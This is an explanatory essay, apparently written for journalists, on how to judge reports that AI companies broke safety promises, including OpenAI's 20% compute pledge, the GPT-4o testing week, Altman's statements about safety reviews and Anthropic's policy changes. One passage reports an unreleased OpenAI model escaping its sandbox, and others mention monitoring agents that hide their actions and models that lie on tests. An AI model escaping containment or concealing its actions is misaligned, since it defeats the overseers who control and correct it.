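The team's share of the company's chips would also overstate its share of the computing work if its old chips were slower than average. If they did half as much work as the average chip, two percent of the chips would do one percent of the work. A reporter should ask the sources whether they were counting chips, hours or operations.

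Kahn's sources gave no exact share, but all of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, which is the right base. The New Yorker's sources gave a number but didn't specify the base. Together, the two stories make a strong case that OpenAI missed the first schedule, unless the insiders are badly wrong. The case that it missed the second is weaker, because a team that got 5% would also have gotten nothing close to 20%.

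### Whether the bulk could still have come

OpenAI never said publicly that it would leave most of the compute until the fourth year, but Leike's research plan makes the idea more plausible. He told Filan that the team wanted to know after two years which techniques worked, and after three to have mostly finished an AI system that could do alignment research itself. Running many copies of that system would then use most of the compute. He also said in 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use its share wisely. A small first-year compute budget could have been part of this plan.

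The refused requests count against that explanation. If the team had been using little compute because its methods weren't ready, it would have had no reason to keep asking for more. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

The refusals also suggest a reading of the promise that doesn't depend on a schedule. Leike told Filan that the commitment "basically tells us" there would be compute for the work, and that he was optimistic about getting more than 20% if the team found a good use for it. On this reading, OpenAI promised a reserve that researchers could draw on when they needed it, and broke that promise by turning down sound requests from a team far below its limit. This fits the purpose of the promise better than a yearly quota does. A reporter would still have to find out what the requests were for and whether OpenAI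 refused them permanently or only for that quarter, when the chips may have been in use.

Murati's reported remark is further evidence of what executives intended. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to her about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Her remark would not release OpenAI from the promise, but it makes a plan to deliver in the fourth year less likely, since an executive who knew of such a plan would more naturally have told him to wait. It also conflicts with Leike's statement in July 2023 that OpenAI had picked 20% partly because a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could "realistically do this". However, the New Yorker paraphrased a private conversation, and Murati may have meant only that the team could not have so much compute that year.

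If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the end, the low share in the first year didn't break the promise, so the accusation has to rest on the company's disbanding of the team in May 2024. Disbanding the team is good evidence that OpenAI had given up on the plan. In reply to Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach to safety that Kahn interpreted as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future ones safe. Tech Brew recounts that two years later, when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply suggests that OpenAI was not about to give such researchers most of the promised compute.

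Disbanding the team does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team. It reassigned the team's remaining members within the company and could have given the work to others. The four years end on July 5, 2027, so on this reading the company could still deliver.

Kahn's headline that OpenAI promised the compute "but never delivered" was accurate in the narrow sense that nobody had received it. But readers would naturally have taken it to mean that delivery was already due, which holds under the even schedules but not the late one. It would have been safer to say that OpenAI disbanded the team after giving it a small fraction of the promised compute.

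### Altman's version of August 2024

In a letter to Altman on July 22, 2024, five senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited the original announcement in a footnote but left out both "secured to date" and the reference to superintelligence. OpenAI's answer, given two months after Kahn's story, would make most of the arithmetic above unnecessary.

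OpenAI replied through Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns*. The company wrote that in July 2023 it had promised to devote at least a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to AI safety over several years. It said it had "always intended" the promise to cover safety work throughout the company, not only one team's, and that it was still keeping the promise. On August 1, Altman posted much the same thing. He began "as we said last july" and promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, which reproduces the post.

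This differs from OpenAI's announcement the previous July, which reserved the compute for a single problem, although the company was right that it had never reserved it for a single team. The announcement describes the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that work such as fixing jailbreaks and automatically monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product.

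If the promise covered all safety work, OpenAI might already have been meeting much of it when it was made. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were working on aligning existing models, compared with about twenty on Superalignment. If the compute for that larger project counted, the promise would have required little of the "really significant step up" in alignment spending that he described to Wiblin. The wider reading therefore fits the 2023 text poorly. It also can't be treated as a revision of the promise, because OpenAI first offered it after the conduct that Kahn had reported.

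Altman's post might still be a new promise, to be judged separately from the original. It gives no end date and no date for measuring total compute, so a literal reader could apply it to OpenAI's whole current total. If that total was 300 units a year in August 2024, OpenAI would have to give 60 units a year to safety. That is three times as much as the strictest reading of the original promise requires, but the purpose is much easier to satisfy because safety work of every kind would count.

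*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gave the company's estimate for its new monitoring. Neither report shows that OpenAI was spending the 20% it promised, because that depends on what the compute was for.

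The two numbers match by coincidence. An overhead is normally a percentage of the work it is added to, while the 2023 promise was a percentage of a fixed amount of compute. If the monitoring covered 500 units of work a year, it would use another 100 units, more than the strictest schedule requires for all four years combined. If monitoring counts toward the promise, OpenAI could keep the entire promise in its final year without doing any research on superintelligence.

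Experiments on how to catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing arguably should count toward the 20 percent, because the 2023 plan included using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and automating the search for problematic behavior. Routine monitoring of the agents that OpenAI uses every day looks more like safety work on current models, which the announcement treated as separate. A reporter who asks OpenAI how much compute it uses for safety should therefore ask for a figure for each kind of work.

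### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful document would be a budget paper from around July 2023 that converted the 20% into a number of chips or hours and gave delivery dates, because it could show which schedule OpenAI intended. If no such paper exists, that would support the source who said there was never a metric, and OpenAI would find it hard to maintain that it had always planned to deliver in the fourth year.

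To calculate the share, a reporter needs OpenAI's inventory and outstanding purchase orders on July 5, 2023, and its records of the compute each project received in every quarter since. The project records need to include flex grants, the type of chip and a description of each project, because a total labeled "safety" would not show the distinction the case depends on.

If the promise was to hold compute in reserve for the team, a reporter needs much less evidence to check whether OpenAI kept it. A few dated refusals, together with the team's budget for the same quarters, would show whether OpenAI turned down requests while the team was far below its share. A former team member might well have kept copies of the refusals or be able to describe them in detail.

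The senators asked what percentage of its compute OpenAI was dedicating to safety research only if the company answered no to their first question, so it could answer yes without giving a figure. A reporter should ask for the figure either way. After July 5, 2027, OpenAI can no longer reply that most of the compute is still to come.

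## Anonymous sources and insiders who disagree

Kahn's six sources on OpenAI's computing power were anonymous, as insiders in these stories usually are. Readers cannot question these sources or look up their records, so they depend on the newsroom's rules for printing anonymous claims.

The Associated Press (AP) allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the story and can't be obtained any other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. AP also routinely wants more than one independent source, and a manager must approve the use of the material. Reporters should describe the source as specifically as they can and, when relevant, explain the source's motive.

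Reuters' *Standards & Values* permits a story based on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only with special authorization. Reporters who have one source may not write "sources." When they pursue a story on their own initiative, they should try to disprove it as well as prove it. For a story about a broken commitment, this means checking whether any definition excludes the model from the commitment and looking for insiders who think the tests were fine.

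These rules matter most when an editor applies them to each claim separately. A story with a dozen sources can still contain a claim that rests on only one of them, and that claim is often the most quotable. AP's ban on anonymous opinion also excludes much of what unhappy employees want to say. "The tests took a week" is information, but "the leadership doesn't care about safety" is an opinion, and readers can't weigh an opinion without knowing whose it is.

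The Online News Association's *Confidential sources*, written mainly by the journalism teacher Steve Buttry, recommends two questions for judging whether a source is in a position to know: "How do you know that?" and "How else do you know that?" If the source heard it from a colleague, the reporter should ask for help reaching that colleague. If it came from a document, the reporter can ask for a copy and may not need to cite the source at all.

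### How a story's wording reveals its sources

Careful newspapers use coded phrases to tell readers something about how they know a fact. *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (Willison, 2023) explains these phrases using a New York Times story by Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac about the feuds on OpenAI's board before it fired Altman in November 2023. The table gives four of the phrases and the doubts each one leaves.

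| Wording | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An email "viewed by The New York Times" | Someone showed the reporters the email | Whether they saw the rest of the exchange |
| "three people who were on the call" | Three participants gave matching accounts | Whether they had compared recollections |
| "a person involved in the conversations" | The reporters trusted one participant | Whether other participants would agree |
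| "two people familiar with the board's deliberations" | Two people were well placed to hear what happened | Whether either was present, and whether both heard it from the same person |

"Familiar with" is the weakest of these phrases. Willison reads it to mean that the sources probably heard about an event from people who took part. That makes them credible, but they may not have witnessed the event themselves.

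A single source can still be right. The Times relied on one participant for its claim that senior OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed removing Helen Toner from the board. Almost two years later, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had discussed removing her with Altman and had supported it at least at one point (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, October 2025). The transcript also bears on the dispute over safety approvals described below.

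### When three sources count as one

Willison notes that reporters like to confirm a claim with several sources, ideally ones who don't know each other. The reason is easiest to see with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, or 80% likely to be true.

Suppose a reporter starts at even odds that a claim is true, and each source would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Each source who makes the claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by four. Three sources with separate knowledge raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. But if all three heard the claim from one colleague, only the colleague's knowledge counts, and the odds are 4 to 1, no matter how many others heard it from the same colleague.

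A reporter usually doesn't know which case applies, and even a small chance that the sources share an origin weakens the evidence considerably. Three people who know a fact separately will rarely all be wrong, but if they are repeating one colleague, they will all repeat that colleague's mistake. If there is a 10% chance that all three were repeating one colleague, the odds that the claim is true fall from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1, and the risk that it is false roughly triples, to almost 5%. With a 50% chance, the odds are only about 6 to 1.

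Former members of one small team are often independent sources for some facts but not for others. If three of them each remember a manager turning down their own request for resources, they count as three sources. But if all three learned the team's total budget from its leader, they count as one source for that figure. A reporter would learn more about the total from someone in finance who had never worked with the team.

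A shared grievance weakens the evidence even if the former colleagues never compared notes. People who are angry with the same managers tend to interpret an ambiguous event in the same unfavorable way. If the grievance raised each source's chance of making the claim when it was false from 20% to 40%, each source would only double the odds that the claim was true, and three would raise even odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The discount should be larger for claims about managers' intentions than for claims about their actions.

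Insiders who disagree can be treated the same way. If an equally well-placed insider denies the claim, the reporter should divide the odds by four. With three independent sources and one dissenter, the odds are still 16 to 1. But if the three sources all got the claim from the same place, the denial brings the odds back to even, which is not yet enough to support a story.

### Who speaks, and why

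People who know what happened inside an AI company nearly always have some interest in how the public sees it. Employees and former employees may own equity, which gives them a financial reason to keep quiet about problems. Sutskever testified that he still had a stake in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left in 2024, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests make it harder to dismiss his most damaging testimony, that in 2023 he had believed Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". But he also had other interests, since he had founded a new AI company and had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the firing.

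Non-disparagement terms, such as those in OpenAI's exit agreements, silence critics but leave satisfied former employees free to talk. If few former employees will criticize a company that uses such terms, a reporter should not conclude that few are critical.

Insiders who leave for a rival may gain when OpenAI looks bad. Jan Leike left OpenAI complaining about a lack of resources and joined Anthropic the same month. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Helen Toner had praised Anthropic the previous October while sitting on OpenAI's board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But people who have left also no longer need OpenAI's goodwill, and some may have changed employers because they believed what they were saying.

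Lawsuits produce testimony that no reporter could get, but one side's lawyers choose much of it. Much of the public evidence about Altman comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk could benefit from hindering a competitor to his own AI company, xAI, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* observed. OpenAI made the same point in its defense, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But witnesses in a lawsuit testify under oath, and the other side can question them. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted how little of his own evidence he had checked.

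These motives affect who talks to a reporter, which is separate from whether they tell the truth. Suppose 40 people worked on a release, and ten of them thought the safety tests were rushed. If five of those ten speak to a reporter, and only one of the other 30 does, the reporter will hear from five critics and one defender, even though critics were outnumbered three to one. Every critic may have described the tests accurately. The reporter could safely print how long the tests took, but not that "most employees" were unhappy with them.

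Reporters can limit this problem by interviewing people who did not volunteer and by disclosing how many declined to talk. The Online News Association advises reporters to be more willing to grant confidentiality to a reluctant source they approached than to an eager one who approached them. A source's motive matters less when a reporter can check the claim. A dated email from a bitter former employee is still evidence, although someone has to confirm that it is genuine and complete.

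### The week of testing before GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week. Three people, who feared retaliation, said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

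Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Speaking anonymously, a representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the new protocol, confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in one week. He said this was enough time but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The team later decided not to work that way again.

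So both sides agreed about the week. The representative's confirmation is stronger evidence than a fourth anonymous critic's account would have been, because he was defending the company and knew the schedule. The insiders disagreed about whether a week was enough, and the Post could not have settled that by finding more people who felt rushed.

The representative's anonymity is a little awkward. Newsrooms generally want company spokespeople to give their names, and he gave OpenAI's fullest defense without readers being able to hold him accountable for it. But the Online News Association makes an exception for spokespeople who reveal something unflattering about their own organization, and he had done that.

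The Post opened its story with OpenAI's promise to the White House that it would rigorously test new models, and began the next sentence with "But this spring". Readers would naturally infer that OpenAI had broken the promise, although the story doesn't say so. OpenAI did not dispute that the promise applied. Held said the company had conducted "extensive internal and external" tests to comply with it.

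The White House commitments require testing but set no minimum time for it. If any genuine test before release is enough, OpenAI kept its promise. I think a stricter reading is better, under which the company had to test in a way that could affect its decision, since a test that cannot stop or change a launch protects nobody. A week might then be plenty for a well-prepared team, but even a month would be too little if the managers had already decided to ignore the results.

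The representative's account helps OpenAI because it suggests that the testing wasn't only for show. He said that in April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

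The team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyze them. Even a thorough test achieves little if nobody has time to think about the results. Many employees expected the model to pass, which makes a hurried test less dangerous but may also explain why managers were willing to treat the test as a formality.

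OpenAI might also have broken its own *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company called this a "living document" describing its processes, so it could argue that it had not promised to follow every step. Even if it had promised that, someone would need to identify a step it skipped. "We basically failed at the process" might mean that OpenAI left out a required review, or that it carried out every review badly. The Post's story does not identify a skipped step, and a reporter who had the framework could have asked the source to name one.

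The named critics in the story do not fill the gap either. William Saunders, a former research engineer who complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, before these tests. Leike's statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is a judgment about the company's priorities, not a description of the GPT-4o tests.

Three records would show whether the tests could have changed the launch: a note of the fallback plan from April, the date the advisory group received the results, and the date OpenAI's leaders approved the release. If the leaders approved the release before the results arrived, OpenAI would have broken its promise under the stricter reading. Without those records, a reporter can say that OpenAI rushed the tests, which its representative more or less admitted, but not that it broke its promise to test.

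### What Altman said about safety approvals

A harder conflict is over what Altman told colleagues about the safety reviews that OpenAI's models needed. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In an update for the Bletchley summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies had defined capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would trigger a DSB review before its first release or later deployment. It said they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

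Apart from Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, the two main allegations appear in an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

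The other allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi summarizes Hagey as reporting that Altman told Murati the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the DSB, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying this.

Murati has since supported this under oath. According to a report by The Verge, carried by TechYes (2026), a lawyer asked her in a deposition whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's decision. She answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Her testimony is much better evidence than a remark by "a person familiar with the matter", because she gave her name, took part in the conversation and risked a perjury charge if she lied.

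Her answer has limits, though. The lawyer asked for her understanding, and she could know that Altman's statement did not match Kwon's without knowing why. Altman might have lied, misheard Kwon, or taken a tentative view for a final one. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", so a reporter who presents her as a witness to a broken safety promise overstates what she said.

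### How many people know about GPT-4 Turbo

According to DW, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that during cross-examination Molo listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley. Several people's separate bad experiences with Altman are good evidence about his general honesty, but they may add very little support for the particular claim about GPT-4 Turbo.

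Sutskever's role shows why. Before the firing, the outside directors asked him for screenshots to support his complaints, and he sent them a 52-page memo. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In his deposition, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, though he had thought at the time that he did.

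Other parts of the memo had passed through more people. Sutskever wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. It did not occur to Sutskever to check with Lightcap. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

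The memo, the directors' knowledge of its contents and later articles about it therefore don't count as three more sources besides Murati. Using the earlier numbers, if she alone moves even odds to 4 to 1, Sutskever's repetition leaves them at 4 to 1. Direct confirmation from Kwon would raise them to 16 to 1, and arguably higher, since Kwon stayed at OpenAI and would be contradicting his own chief executive. Hagey's report of a denial is a good start, but a reporter would want to know whether it came from Kwon himself or from Murati's account of what he had told her.

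Expert testimony at the trial could also make the evidence look stronger than it was. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side called, criticized OpenAI's practices on the assumption that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained that Schizer was taking Molo's version of the facts as given. A less careful story could easily have reported that an expert had found Altman's conduct unacceptable, even though Schizer did not know whether the conduct had occurred.

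### Altman's replies

Altman has mostly answered the accusations in general terms. When Molo asked whether he agreed with the four witnesses, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He also refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Mendocino Voice's account of the cross-examination includes no specific answer about GPT-4 Turbo. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers called the questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

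"Miscommunication" is a real defense to the charge that Altman lied, particularly if he made the claim in conversation, but not to the narrower charge that what he said was wrong. A reporter should put that charge to him by quoting the alleged statement and asking whether he made it and what Kwon had told him.

OpenAI could also point to the law firm's review of the firing. According to a published summary, the firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", as Fortune (2024) reported. This is good evidence against any story that the board removed Altman because a model was dangerous. It doesn't contradict Murati or Toner, because directors could lose trust in a chief executive who misreported safety approvals even if they thought every model was safe.

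Altman answered some other allegations more specifically when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated him for the New Yorker in 2026. In passages that thezvi quotes, he said that he did not remember one disputed exchange with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and that he remembered another differently. Farrow and Marantz also reviewed the documents that Sutskever and Amodei had collected. They found no "smoking gun" in either set, but they did find an accumulation of alleged deceptions, including some about safety requirements, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own. Together, these allegations support a story about Altman's reputation among his colleagues. They should make a reporter somewhat more willing to believe the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, but they can't replace evidence of what Altman said about that model.

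### What documents from the time can settle

Unlike the testimony, Sutskever's screenshots predate both Musk's lawsuit and Murati's competing company. Murati gave them to him in 2023, so neither can explain why she complained. The screenshots also don't depend on anyone's memory. They are weaker evidence of what Altman said, because Murati testified that she went to Kwon after speaking with Altman, and a screenshot can't capture a conversation unless someone described it in writing.

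Documents can also complicate the account of the person who supplies them. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reported on the messages and exhibits behind Murati's testimony under a subheading saying they "mostly confuse her own story". Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, then turned against the board that acted on it. Sutskever also came to support Altman's return. It is fair to ask how serious the two thought the complaints were, but their reversals don't show that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo.

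The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is really several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Question | Best evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman tell Murati that the legal department had cleared the model to skip the DSB? | Murati's testimony | A message in Altman's own words |
| Had the department cleared it? | Murati's check with Kwon, and Hagey's report of a denial | Kwon's testimony, or his messages to Altman |
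| Did Altman know that his statement was wrong? | Colleagues' accounts of similar behavior, against his claim of miscommunication | A record of what Kwon told him beforehand |
| Did the model skip the review? | Musk's lawyer says so, but Sutskever did not know | The DSB's records |
| Did the rules require a review? | Microsoft's general description of the thresholds | The thresholds, and the model's test results |

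Only the last two questions bear directly on whether OpenAI broke a safety commitment. If GPT-4 Turbo fell below the thresholds, OpenAI could have released it without a review and broken no rule, even if Altman had misled Murati about the lawyers. If the model went through the DSB, his alleged statement would still matter to his colleagues but would not show that a safeguard had failed. Zvi considers the alleged lie highly unacceptable but thinks skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision. Microsoft's update describes how the process worked and does not promise a review of every model, so it is a weak basis for alleging a broken promise.

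The trial was unlikely to answer these questions. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge warned the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The jury had to decide Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, and it could do that without deciding what Kwon had told Altman.

On the present evidence, a reporter can write that Murati testified that Altman had misstated the legal department's view about a safety review. To write that OpenAI skipped a required safety review, the reporter would need evidence from the last two rows of the table.

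The dispute over the three enhancements to GPT-4 should be easier to resolve, because Altman allegedly made that statement to the directors, several of whom could say what they heard. The board's minutes may record it too. Microsoft wrote that teams prepared "detailed artefacts" for each DSB review, including records of how they had measured and managed the risks. If Toner was right, the DSB's records should show that only one of the three enhancements had been approved when Altman spoke. Microsoft, a co-defendant in Musk's lawsuit, should have its own copies. It has little reason to volunteer them, but they would let a reporter check Toner's account without relying on anyone who had fallen out with Altman.

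## How companies answer, and what each answer is worth

When reporters can't get a company's internal records, its reply to the allegation may be the best evidence they will see. A useful reply disputes one of the four parts of the claim. Once reporters identify which part, they can work out what evidence would support the reply and what to ask next.

| Reply | Part it attacks | What makes it a good answer | What to ask next |
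|---|---|---|---|
| "We promised nothing specific" | Existence | Nobody could say what would have broken the statement | What did you want people to expect when you said it? |
| "That release wasn't covered" | Scope | The company wrote the definition before the release | Who decided this, and when? |
| "It isn't due yet" | Lack of excuse | The text gives a date or a period | On what date would you agree that it was late? |
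| "The policy had changed" | Lack of excuse | The company published the new text before the conduct | What would the old text have required? |
| "We complied in substance" | Non-performance | Another step served the same purpose | Which step did you replace, and with what? |
| "It didn't happen as described" | Usually non-performance | Someone with access to the records denies a particular fact | Which detail is wrong, and who checked? |
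| "No comment" | None | A court order or a contract prevents an answer | Can you confirm or deny this one fact? |

OpenAI's argument that the commitment didn't cover GPT-4.1 was a good one because the White House definition predated the release. An answer that relies on someone else's judgment needs to be checked with that person. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says Altman allegedly stated that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. It says the company's lead counsel "refuted" this, but "denied" would be more accurate, since to refute a statement is to prove it wrong.

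A reporter can easily test the answer "It isn't due yet" by asking for a due date. Google told Fortune on April 9, 2025, that its model card was forthcoming and published one a week later, so that answer held up fairly well. If a company won't name a date after which it would accept that it was late, the reporter should print that.

### The case for "nothing specific was promised"

A company that makes a promise, rather than stating an aim it hopes to meet, has told people what they can rely on, so they must be able to tell when it has failed. If journalists treat an aim as a promise, they blame the company for breaking terms it never accepted and mislead readers about which protections exist. Someone who believes every lab has promised outside testing may see no need for a law requiring it.

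Reporting that a company broke a promise it never made also discourages companies from making real ones. xAI's framework set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie on one test, so critics could accuse it of exceeding that limit. A company that had written only that it "values honesty" would have given them nothing to measure. If both companies get the same headline, company lawyers have a reason to delete the number. The public loses most when companies stop making detailed promises, because those are the ones outsiders can check.

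This is a strong argument, but a company that benefited from a statement can't fairly dismiss it later as empty. Jan Leike called OpenAI's 20% compute pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", according to a passage of the New Yorker's 2026 investigation that thezvi quotes. The researchers who stayed because of the pledge gave up other jobs. A company can also benefit from the public's goodwill, or from ministers who cite its cooperation as a reason not to legislate.

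When a company calls its commitments meaningless, the statement is also worth taking seriously because the company is withdrawing most of the reassurance it has offered. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that voluntary public commitments were the main way for AI companies to reassure the public, and that the public had no good way to tell whether companies were keeping them (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*).

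Still, the fact that a company benefited from a statement shows that people relied on it but doesn't establish what they were entitled to. Researchers who stayed at OpenAI because of the compute pledge could point to a specific amount and time period. A recruit who joined another company because it "takes safety seriously" has a reasonable complaint if it doesn't, but can't claim that those words required it to publish a report by a particular date.

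Critics also point out that companies may choose vague wording deliberately. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and a reporter could reasonably do the same with a framework a company wrote alone. This approach suits the White House and Seoul commitments less well because governments helped write them.

Drafts could show whether the vagueness was deliberate, but they might not help prove a breach. Suppose an early draft required a safety report on release day, and the company had the deadline removed. The company clearly understood the question of timing and refused to be bound by that date. "Company removed deadline from safety promise" would be a good story, and more accurate than "Company broke safety promise".

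### Boasts and deceptive claims

Under the American legal doctrine of puffery, nobody can win a lawsuit over a boast so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan on its own was a statement of opinion. The court also accepted that the slogan became misleading once Papa John's ran it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claims affected what people bought.

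The rule against deception covers claims that people can reasonably rely on. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In 2020 it alleged that the video-calling company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which only the participants in a call can unlock, while keeping keys that could give Zoom itself access to meetings. Zoom settled the case. An engineer could check Zoom's claim by examining how it encrypted calls, which is not possible with a general boast, such as that a pizza is better.

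AI companies' statements include both puffery and factual claims. When the New York Times asked OpenAI about its critics in June 2024, a spokeswoman said the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". That is close to pure puffery, and a reporter would be wrong to call it a broken promise after an accident. A statement that a named board reviewed a named model before release, however, is a factual claim.

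A promise about the future falls between these cases. It was deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but a later failure to keep it doesn't prove that. Mira Murati's reported remark that the 20% pledge had never been realistic therefore also bears on whether the pledge was deceptive. If OpenAI's leaders already believed this on July 5, 2023, the announcement misled people that day, whatever schedule it allowed. A reporter would need a message or budget from before the announcement to show that they believed it then.

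A company that defends a safety statement in a lawsuit as puffery is arguing that no reasonable person would have relied on it. Winning with that argument does not show that the statement was true. Readers would probably like to know that the company made this argument.

### When the policy changed

Anthropic has changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), several times since publishing it in September 2023. In the original, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releasing models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. The third version, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors continued, the world might become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.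 Anthropic also promises regular reports on risk.

Anthropic revised the policy openly, announcing the change, giving reasons and publishing the new text. The policy had always allowed amendments. TIME was right to report that the company had "dropped" its pledge. To show a breach, a reporter would need evidence that before February 24 Anthropic had trained or released a model that the old text required it to hold back.

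People who had relied on the pledge could still feel let down. A promise to pause matters most when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that its newest models had reached the next danger threshold. Dropping the promise then is more troubling than dropping it years earlier would have been, though neither is a breach.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so it no longer had to protect their weights against some insiders with access to the systems that handled them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The change prevented a breach if Anthropic could not have met the old standard by then; otherwise, it made little difference to that release. A fair reporter would give both dates and ask Anthropic whether it could have met the old standard in time.

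In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted to a small breach: it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. In the same announcement, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, but the change was not retroactive, so the earlier evaluations were still late. Under the verdicts used here, Anthropic kept that part of its promise late, and a headline about "broken safety rules" would need to be accompanied closely by the fact that the delay was three days.

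The FTC has made a similar distinction for privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC's 2004 complaint, it then rented the information to marketers, rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC objected to both the original rentals and the retroactive change. By analogy, an AI company can change its commitments for its next model, but the change doesn't cancel what it already owed under the earlier policy.

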